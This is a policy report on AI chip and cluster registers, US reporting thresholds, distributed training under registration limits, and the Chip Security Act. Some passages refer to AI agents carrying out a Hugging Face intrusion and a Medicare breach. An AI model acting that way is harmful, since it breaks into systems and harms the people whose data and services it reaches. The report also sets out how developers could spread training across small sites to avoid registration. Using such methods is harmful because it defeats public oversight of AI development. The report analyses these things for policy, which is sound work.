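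In-house chips create a different gap. Google designs its TPUs and installs most of them in its own data centres, so a register that relied on reports of sale would miss those chips. This explains why Convergence Analysis wrote in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, whereas Epoch AI attributes only about half of all shipped AI chips to Nvidia. The first figure covers companies that sell chips, and Convergence Analysis notes that most other designers rent out access to theirs instead. It concludes that the US government could enforce registration by working with only two or three companies. That is right for chips that are sold, but a full register would also need reports from Google, Amazon and others about the chips they build for themselves. Belfield's list includes these companies. They are large American companies with a lot to lose, so this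 may be the easiest gap to close.

Chinese-made chips would be much harder to include, because Huawei has no reason to report to a US agency. Their number is also uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports export controls, puts Huawei's capacity at only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 share at 6%. Together, these figures imply that the world makes only about 3.3 million AI chips a year, which is hard to reconcile with 20 million shipped by late 2025. On either estimate, Chinese-made chips are a small share of the total now, but that share could grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a register depends on a concentration of manufacturing that may not last.

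Resale abroad is a legal problem as well as a practical one. The United States requires American companies to report transfers of some military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. The US government could try to extend its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Companies that refused to report could then lose access to American supply chains, including future chips. A cloud company that wants next year's chips would take this threat seriously, but a dealer selling off old stock might not.

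A register would also have to account for many scrapped chips. CNAS makes a rough estimate that around 5% of Nvidia A100s fail each year in heavy use, assuming that they fail about five times as often as the manufacturer's specification implies. At that rate, a million out of 20 million chips would fail each year, although technicians could repair some. Shavit proposes an investigation when an owner reports the loss or destruction of a large number of chips. But a company with 50,000 chips would expect about 2,500 failures in an ordinary year, so 100 false reports would be hard to notice.

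### Decay and auditing

Even a register that began with perfect information would lose accuracy as people failed to report transfers. Consider a million chips with correct entries on the first day, and suppose that 20% of them change hands each year. These numbers are invented. If owners fail to report a quarter of the transfers, then 5% of the correct entries go wrong each year (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). The share that is still correct after n years is:

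correct share = (1 − share changing hands × share unreported)ⁿ

| Transfers unreported | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 25% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

The formula assumes that a wrong entry stays wrong. This is slightly pessimistic, because a later owner might correct the record by reporting a sale. But that owner would have to admit to having bought the chip off the books, and most such buyers probably wouldn't report it.

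The register would also become inaccurate faster for small holders than for large ones. Suppose that large companies hold 900,000 of the chips, transfer 5% of them each year and fail to report one transfer in twenty. Small firms and dealers hold the other 100,000, transfer half of them each year and fail to report half of those transfers. After five years, 99% of the large companies' entries are still correct, but only 24% of the small holders' are. The register's overall accuracy could truthfully be published as 91%, even though an investigator looking for a small operator would find the wrong name about three times in four.

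Random inspections can measure this decay, but they hardly repair it. CNAS gives a formula for the number of inspections that BIS would need. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, each random draw has a chance of 1 − N/S of missing all of them. To be confident at level p of finding at least one, BIS needs this many draws:

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 chips in a stock of 1 million have been smuggled, inspecting about 229 chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating the check every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. This is surprisingly few, but it is enough for CNAS's purpose of noticing when someone has diverted enough chips for a large training cluster.

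Catching a small attacker would take many more inspections. By the same formula, BIS would need about 144,000 to have a 90% chance of finding even one of 16 missing chips among a million. Because BIS would draw its sample only from chips on the register, it would also never find a chip that someone had bought before the register opened or had falsely reported as destroyed. And if 23% of the entries were wrong, as in the middle row of the table after five years, 500 inspections would find about 115 bad entries and leave nearly 230,000 others uncorrected.

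A chain-of-custody rule gives owners a better reason to report. Shavit and Belfield both propose such a rule, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a chip that goes missing. A seller who doesn't report a sale therefore remains liable for where the chip goes next. Belfield applies the rule only to diversion. A legislature could extend it to incidents by requiring the last recorded owner to explain how a chip ended up in an attacker's hands. This wouldn't identify the attacker, but investigators could question someone with a strong reason to help.

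### Objections to a central list

Privacy is a real objection for everyone except big companies, for whom it is the least serious one. Sastry and colleagues worry about oppressive governments, but point out that governments already track many transactions. American businesses, for example, have to report cash payments of more than $10,000. They mainly suggest exempting small users and concentrating on large operators. CNAS likewise suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market.

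The exemption protects most individuals and would barely hinder a search for large training clusters, but it would hinder incident investigations much more. Eight H100s cost $272,000 at their launch price, so the exemption would cover many buyers besides hobbyists. Two such purchases would supply all 16 chips in the Norwegian example. A rule against splitting orders would help a little, although CNAS admits that smugglers could ignore a similar rule.

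A complete list would also be valuable to spies and saboteurs. It would show a rival government how much computing power each company had and, if it included locations, where to attack it. The biggest sites are hard to hide and many are already in public databases, so a leak would reveal more about smaller sites and any military ones. Belfield suggests that states share only limited, aggregated information about their data centres. The register's keeper could also record each chip's owner and country centrally, while leaving the exact address with the owner. Location checks based on how quickly a chip replies to a server might also reveal only a general area, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

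If the central list left out addresses, an investigator would have to request them from the owner. This extra step seems acceptable if the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner might treat the request as a warning and move the chips or delete records. The register's keeper also has to guard against intruders who change entries, for instance by marking stolen chips as scrapped. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof records, possibly using a blockchain. That would make old entries harder to alter, but it wouldn't prevent an owner from submitting a false one.

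The cost to BIS looks manageable. CNAS puts a pilot at less than $1 million, because BIS could use some of its existing inspection capacity. A full programme with 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million, roughly the price of 320 H100s in 2022, and most of that would pay for 33 staff. Ten times as many inspections would add less than $1 million, because the offices could already handle them.

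Money for BIS has been hard to get, though. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that the agency has fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million for all its work, of which chips are a small part. The register would take more than 5% of that budget. CNAS asked Congress to give BIS about $57 million a year in new funding, which would pay for the register and modernise the agency's enforcement. Its estimate mainly covers inspections. Companies would also have to pay for reporting transfers and replacing chips they had sent away by post.

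Foreign resistance could be harder to overcome. Convergence Analysis expects substantial pushback from US allies if Washington demands reports about sales between companies in other countries. CNAS's proposed inspections might provoke the same reaction, since foreign companies would have to hand over equipment to a US agency at short notice. Belfield expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent a system that limits their access to chips, much as some states resent the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for allowing only certain countries to have nuclear weapons. China might also see the system as hostile. Belfield replies that US export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that an agreement would at least offer a way to relax them. This reply is reasonable for China but weaker for countries that can buy the chips now.

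An international body to keep the register would be more acceptable than BIS, but someone would have to create it first. For inspections, CNAS suggests an intermediate arrangement. Countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and India would run their own checks on buyers, with American training and perhaps trade concessions in return. National registers could work the same way, with each government holding its own entries in a common format. The Portuguese police in the earlier example would then send their request to Norway.

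## The US plan for reporting large computing clusters

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and in 2024 it came close to keeping a national record of its largest clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Under the same order, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and computing power. This second requirement amounted to a register of sites, and it applied to owners even if they never trained a model.

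### The order and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, BIS, the agency that enforces export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. BIS then proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations set up under US law, including their foreign branches. They would have to report if, within the next six months, they planned to do either of two things:

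- carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds at the time, all of them large technology companies.

Companies would email a notice to BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, would list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that each quarter for seven more quarters.

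Companies would have had to report their plans for the next six months, so the government would have learned of a planned cluster before the chips arrived, which isn't possible with an ordinary record of sales. It would have learned of unplanned purchases later. If a company made an unplanned purchase of a cluster on 16 July, its next notice would have been due 91 days later, and BIS might have waited another 30 days for details. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, companies would also have reported what they had done in the past quarter, but the draft rule itself is less clear.

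The draft was also weaker on hardware than the order. It listed four subjects that BIS's questions had to cover: training plans and their security, who held the finished models, the results of safety tests, and other information about safety or national security. The list left out the location and computing power of a cluster, which the order had asked for, though BIS could have added them because the list was only a minimum. The draft also covered those who were getting a cluster, rather than anyone who possessed one, as the order had. It did not explicitly require owners to report selling or closing a cluster, so outdated entries could have built up in the record.

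An investigator might not have been able to see the record anyway. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence but prohibits disclosing it unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The Portuguese police in the earlier example would probably have been refused, and an American police force might not have done better. BIS justified using the Act by arguing that the defence industry needed safe and secure AI models. It said the reports would help ensure that models could withstand cyberattacks and were hard to misuse.

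### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. It is less clear what happened to the proposed rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reports that it had reached the final stage of BIS's agenda by the end of 2024. It was still there in the new administration's first agenda, which is reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

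This may be because the rule had other legal support. The draft also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegates powers under it, so revoking the 2023 order did not automatically end the rule. It could equally be a leftover that nobody had removed. A 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's pending, completed and withdrawn rules by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg doesn't mention it, but the summary only covers rules that affect trade. BIS does not seem to have issued a final version. If it hasn't, the January 2024 survey was the only mandatory collection under the plan.

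### From operations to chips

The cluster threshold is a speed, so converting it into chips requires a single division:

number of chips = 10²⁰ ÷ operations per second of one chip

Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the proposed US reporting threshold as 100 exaflops, or 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At about 1,000 watts each, these chips would draw 100 megawatts, a hundred times the one-megawatt threshold that some researchers have suggested for registering a site.

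The answer also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can train models with either. The draft rule counts "integer or floating-point operations" but doesn't specify a precision, so the table shows results for both. The chip speeds come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, except the TPUv7's, which is based on Epoch AI's estimate that it is 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

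| Chip and precision | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 321,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 167,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 51,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 44,000 |
| Google TPUv7, 8-bit | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 22,000 |

A company with 70,000 H100s would therefore have had to report them under the 8-bit reading but not the 16-bit one. BIS could have settled the precision as easily as it settled two similar questions. It excluded sparsity, which lets chips skip some zeros and lets their makers advertise higher speeds, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

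Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100's TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16-bit and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 at 8-bit, so a threshold of 12 million TPP, for example, equals about 760 H100s at either precision.

The table also shows that a fixed threshold covers more clusters as chips improve, because reaching it takes seven times as many A100s as GB200s. BIS intended to update the thresholds over time, which might have kept the number of reporting companies small, but fixed thresholds would be more useful to an investigator.

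### What would have fallen below the line

Some very large projects would not have been reportable. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes as the largest open model by training compute, on 16,384 H100s. That is 16% of the cluster threshold at 16-bit precision and 32% at 8-bit. The training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also below the threshold for training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below that threshold too.

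In the Norwegian example, the cloud company's 4,000 H100s reach 4% of the cluster threshold at 16-bit precision, and the 16 chips its hidden customer rented reach less than 0.02%. Regardless of its size, the company would have been outside the rule unless it was set up under US law.

It is unclear how many chips ran the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case. If each agent had eight H100s to itself, they would have used 9,600 chips, less than a tenth of the threshold. The real number was probably lower, because one copy of a model can usually serve many agents at once. But the chips may have been part of a cluster big enough to exceed the threshold, in which case its owner would have had to report it however few chips the agents used. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report clusters it rented, because the draft doesn't specify whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster.

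If the rule had been in force and every owner had complied, companies would have filed their notices on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An official could then have phoned everyone on the list, if it was still as short as BIS expected. But the official would probably have known most of the names already. Cluster size would have been even less informative for the Medicare breach, which involved a single agent.

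### Splitting a run across small sites

The 300-gigabit condition creates another gap. If the link between a company's two sites is slower than that, each site counts as a separate cluster. The company could have 75,000 H100s at each site and not have to report either, if performance is measured at 16-bit precision.

Companies have an ordinary reason to spread their hardware across sites, since it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a 2025 design for linking 23 data centres that would draw 10 gigawatts in total, using 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would draw about 435 megawatts on average, several times what 100,000 H100s need, so most of these sites would be reportable on their own.

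The paper's author, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether a well-funded developer could train a large model on hardware spread across sites that were each too small to register. Rahman used the registration threshold from the strictest proposal available, a 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues that would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The threshold in the US plan is about 6,300 times as high.

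Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange data constantly during training, so they need fast links. In the method Rahman studies, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. This takes far less traffic, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much is wasted. It assumes ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, 3,000 times slower than the links in the US definition, and a limit of about two years on training. It also assumes that a regulator is actively looking for hidden sites. The calculation has two main steps:

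effective compute = total compute × efficiency of the distributed run

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × efficiency of the model's design

The second step is necessary because a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer may have to train a smaller model on much more data than is ideal. A well-planned run in one cluster could produce an equally good model with less computing.

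| Effective compute | Rule with this threshold | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Crossing the EU threshold with machines spread across multiple sites costs about three times as much as doing it at one site, which a determined developer could afford. Crossing the highest threshold is harder because it takes thousands of sites, each of which needs power, maintenance and somebody to install the machines.

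The last column doesn't really support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as today's best. A run that nominally reaches 10²⁶ operations produces a model about as good as a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Rahman points out that the adjustment is too harsh on models trained on somewhat more data than the ideal, since developers often do this deliberately to make the finished model cheaper to run. But the model in the last row gets 51 times the ideal ratio of data to size, which is far too much for this objection to apply. The narrower claim that a developer could cross the legal thresholds without registering a site is much better supported.

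The evidence is also stronger for small runs than for large ones. The largest real run using this kind of method, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of what the draft treaty would allow. Reaching the EU threshold would take about 20 times as much, and California's about 200 times. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough new training data and is willing to risk discovery for up to two years, although in the simulations six months is still enough to cross the thresholds. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ operations, but the methods are improving quickly, so large runs could also prove easier than estimated.

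Under the US plan, the developer could have avoided reporting a cluster without splitting its chips between sites. The last row of the table involves about 75,000 H100s, but only 39% of their work counts towards the total. About 30,000 H100s in one building could therefore do the same training in the same time, and they would be below the US cluster threshold at either precision. The developer would still have had to report the training run, since that duty applied wherever the chips were. But without a cluster report to prompt questions, BIS would have been relying on the developer to disclose the run.

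### Memory, witnesses and older chips

Every cluster threshold proposed by governments or researchers before Rahman's paper was based only on speed. Chips differ in their ratio of memory to speed, so two sites with the same total speed can hold models of very different sizes. Rahman recommends also requiring registration when the chips' own memory totals more than 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulator, adding this memory threshold raises the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations by about half and means that roughly five times as many sites are needed for a model of the same quality.

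Each additional site also makes discovery more likely. Running hundreds of sites takes a large workforce, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign programme to reach. Evidence from even one site could lead inspectors to the others. They would do best to visit all the suspected sites at once, because newer training methods can continue after losing a few. Rahman is much less optimistic about detecting the training from internet traffic, which can look like ordinary household use.

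A distributed training run needs extra chips, so Rahman rates a chip register with location verification as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. But makers can't add the tracking features to many chips already in use, so the register would have a gap until those chips wore out.

Older chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because a distributed run can combine different types. Suppose a regulator calculates from the register that a company's chips can perform at most 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, which would put the company below the EU threshold. The company would need only about 11% more computing to cross it, and could get that from old, unregistered chips.

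An investigator looking for someone who only runs a finished model on old chips faces an even wider gap, because separate copies of the model don't need to exchange updates at all.

### Laws that start from the developer or the model

The EU, California and New York regulate developers and their models rather than clusters. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model's safety and have testers try to make it misbehave. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives figures that put GPT-4, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1-405B above this threshold and DeepSeek-V3 below it, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

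An EU notice connects a model to a company, which helps an investigator who already knows which model was involved. It includes little about hardware. The threshold is an amount of computing, and the developer may have bought that computing from several cloud companies in different countries. To find the machines, the investigator would have to ask the developer for its contracts. Those would show where it trained the model, which may be far from where a customer later used it.

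California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish safety information, report certain incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million, enough to buy 40 H100s at Rahman's assumed price of $25,000 each. The incident reports are the most useful part for an investigator, because they come from the company that has the logs and could prompt officials to request those logs. The reports do not inventory chips, and a cloud company that only rents out hardware is not a developer under the law, however large its cluster.

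New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register with the state. Such a register gives officials a legal name and someone to send a demand to, which could save time when a company is slow to respond. But officials would still have to ask the company where its machines are.

All three laws depend on somebody having developed a model. The customer in the Norwegian example developed nothing, so they would not have to notify anyone. If the model was large enough, the police could use an EU notice to find out who built it, but that information was probably already on the page where the customer downloaded it.

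## Chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

US export controls apply to hardware, unlike the EU and state laws on AI developers. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to China, so when chips go there without one, investigators have to find out who held them last and who sent them on. An investigator who seized a rack of chips after an AI incident would face much the same problem, so smuggling prosecutions give some evidence of which records would help.

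### What the prosecutions show

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Prosecutors allege that it passed large quantities on to customers in China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

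The department didn't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of the allegations in court.

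A register based on sales reports would have listed the Southeast Asian company as the owner, because the paperwork named that company. The entry would have become outdated soon after the servers arrived.

According to NonProArchive's reading of the indictment, Supermicro's own compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the customer's orders grew, and the co-founder and the manager worked to get the holds lifted and to weaken the audits. The defendants also allegedly falsified labels and inventories to get past inspections by the manufacturer and the Commerce Department. The evidence in the Justice Department's announcement includes surveillance footage and encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from the authorities. The department did not explain whether the audits, an informant or something else first alerted investigators.

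The messages connect particular people to the alleged diversion, which a list of chips could not have done. A register might have given someone a reason to investigate earlier. The charges came about ten months after the spring 2025 shipments.

A register of sites could have provided a cross-check. If each chip and its share of the server cost between $25,000 and $50,000, $2.5 billion would have bought between 50,000 and 100,000 chips, which would draw 50 to 100 megawatts when running. Few buildings in Southeast Asia can supply that much power, and an official with a list of them could have asked which one the customer was using. The compliance team seems to have had a similar concern, since the indictment alleges that the manager helped produce false leases for data-centre space. But chips in a warehouse draw no power, and a buyer can claim to be waiting for a building to be finished. That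 excuse would have been plausible for the first few months of orders, but less plausible once the orders had reached $2.5 billion.

In a second case, announced on 25 March 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). The three had allegedly tried to buy more than 1,000 servers for over $170 million. 3DTested's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* describes text messages in which they discussed finding a company to act as a go-between for Chinese customers. The charges concern an attempt, so there may have been no diverted chips for a register to detect. The text messages show what the buyers intended, which no hardware record would contain.

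In both cases the chips were supposed to reach China through a company in a third country. A House committee has also cited a November 2025 prosecution over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable. A record of exports from the United States would cover only the shipment to the intermediary company, and the onward shipment to China would show up only if that company reported it or someone checked.

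### How many chips

Adding up the known cases gives only a minimum, because it leaves out smugglers who haven't been caught. Comparing what suspicious buyers have bought with what they have installed would count chips in storage as smuggled. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in China by the end of 2025 spans more than a factor of five.

At the prices assumed above, the servers in the Supermicro case would have contained 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Prosecutors do not claim that all of the servers went to China, but if they had, and all the chips were H100s, they would make up 17% to 34% of Epoch AI's low estimate and 3% to 6% of its high one. Some were B200s, a newer and faster chip, so the shares would be somewhat higher. If the high estimate is right, there would have to be many other schemes of this size, or a very large number of small ones.

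Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the authorities and the press had found a negligible amount of diversion compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the diversion they found is necessarily less than the total. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about a quarter of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the high end is close to what OpenAI was using.

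The disagreement matters less to someone investigating an incident, because even the low estimate is enough chips to give 18,000 attackers the equivalent of 16 H100s each.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, during the weeks when $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. A nearly identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), followed on 15 May. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling its chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

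The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from the bill becoming law to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Export licence holders would also have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's main House sponsor, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment covers any quantity of chips and computers in certain export-control categories if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves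 out ordinary processors, network switches and, by implication, the graphics cards in gaming computers.

The amendment would let the Commerce Department choose from several ways of checking that a chip has not gone to China or another prohibited country:

- regular audits or inventories at the site that the government approved
- certification that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the department trusts
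- location signals, which work by timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place
- any other method that the department finds convincing

A company that certifies its own chips would have to keep continuous control of how they are run, repaired and scrapped. This suits a large American cloud company with its own data centres abroad much better than a reseller, since the cloud company already tracks its equipment and has a lot to lose by lying. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it might accept certification from Microsoft in Ireland but require location signals from a new customer in Malaysia.

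The bill has changed considerably since 2025. The March column below relies on the committee text as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips begin | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What would satisfy the rule | Location verification | Audits, location signals or other options | Audits, certification, location signals or other options |
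| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | The rule "may include" them |
| Study of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger checks, if the study supports them | Mandatory within two more years | Optional | Optional |
| Record of chips and end users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Stronger checks could have taken up to three years to arrive under the 2025 bill, but under the later versions they could take four years or never arrive. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines. This is plausible, since former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had got several bills weakened, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). But the later versions also added consultation with the public and other departments,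 which takes time whether or not industry asked for it.

The reporting duty has changed in content as well as timing. Under the 2025 version, a licence holder had to report a chip that had gone to a different user, even if it had never left the approved country. The later versions cover failures to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country. This is broader in one way, because a chip that simply stops responding could trigger a report. But a company in Malaysia could sell chips to a neighbouring company without triggering one, as long as checks still showed that the chips were not in China. An investigator trying to find out who had the chips at the time of an attack would want to know about that sale.

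The June amendment also leaves out two studies that the 2025 bill called for from the Commerce Department. One was on "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip has been computing, and the other was on ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The department could still look into both under a general provision for other methods. This change got less attention but may matter more for incidents, because workload verification was the only part of the bill that dealt directly with what the machines ran.

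The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, features that restrict where a chip will work, or physical changes to the hardware. The department could therefore learn that a chip had gone missing but be unable to turn it off. Before the House bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster, the Illinois Democrat who cosponsors it, wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he now plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

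### An optional register

All three versions contain a short clause that would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. This record would be a chip register, kept by the department that includes BIS, the agency that CNAS and Convergence Analysis wanted to run one. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory because it would help with enforcement now and could later help verify a treaty.

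The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives strengthens the clause in one respect. The 2025 bill let the department demand information only from companies with export licences, while the amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing exported chips. The department could therefore question a data-centre landlord or a reseller who had never held a licence. It might still struggle to get an answer from a foreign company that needs nothing from the United States.

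The record would leave out most of the world's AI chips, because the amendment does not direct the department to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, which would leave at most 28% for the record to cover. This limit makes sense for a bill about smuggling, since chips still in use in an American data centre have not been smuggled into China, but it makes the record much less useful for dealing with incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents were behind the incidents of 2026, rent most of their computing power from companies based mainly in the United States. If the agents ran on chips in the United States, the record would have had no entry for those chips.

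The Norwegian example is more favourable because the cloud company's 4,000 H100s would count as exported chips, so the department could list them. Chips already in Norway when the rule took effect might be missing from the list until someone sold them, since the bill's requirements apply to exports and later transfers. The Portuguese police would have to ask an American export agency for information about a Norwegian data centre.

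If the department agreed, it would probably give them the name of the cloud company, which they already had. The amendment doesn't define "end user", and a company that buys chips and rents them out could plausibly count as one, in which case its tenants would not appear. Adding the tenants would meet resistance. In January 2026 officials wanted sellers of Nvidia's H200 chips to China to know who their cloud customers were before shipping. Nvidia's top lawyer called this a deal-killer, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of Semafor's reporting.

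The clause also covers only the *current* end user, so past holders would stay on record only if the department chose to keep old entries.

A record like this would need better information than the government has now. Licence files show which sales the department has permitted, not where the chips are. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. A register copied from those files would have wrongly placed all of these chips in China. Sellers' reports can also undercount chips. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's disclosures to the government about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation, fell about 50,000 chips short.

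Even a complete record might not give a chip's exact location. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Knowing the country is enough to detect a chip that has gone to China, but an investigator who needs to preserve logs has to know which building the chip is in.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had privately said in 2025 that it could not build what the bill required without entirely new technology, and that the result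 would be easy to fool. Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that location tracking would make the chips more vulnerable to hackers.

Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an interest in the answer because he cosponsors the bill. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood.

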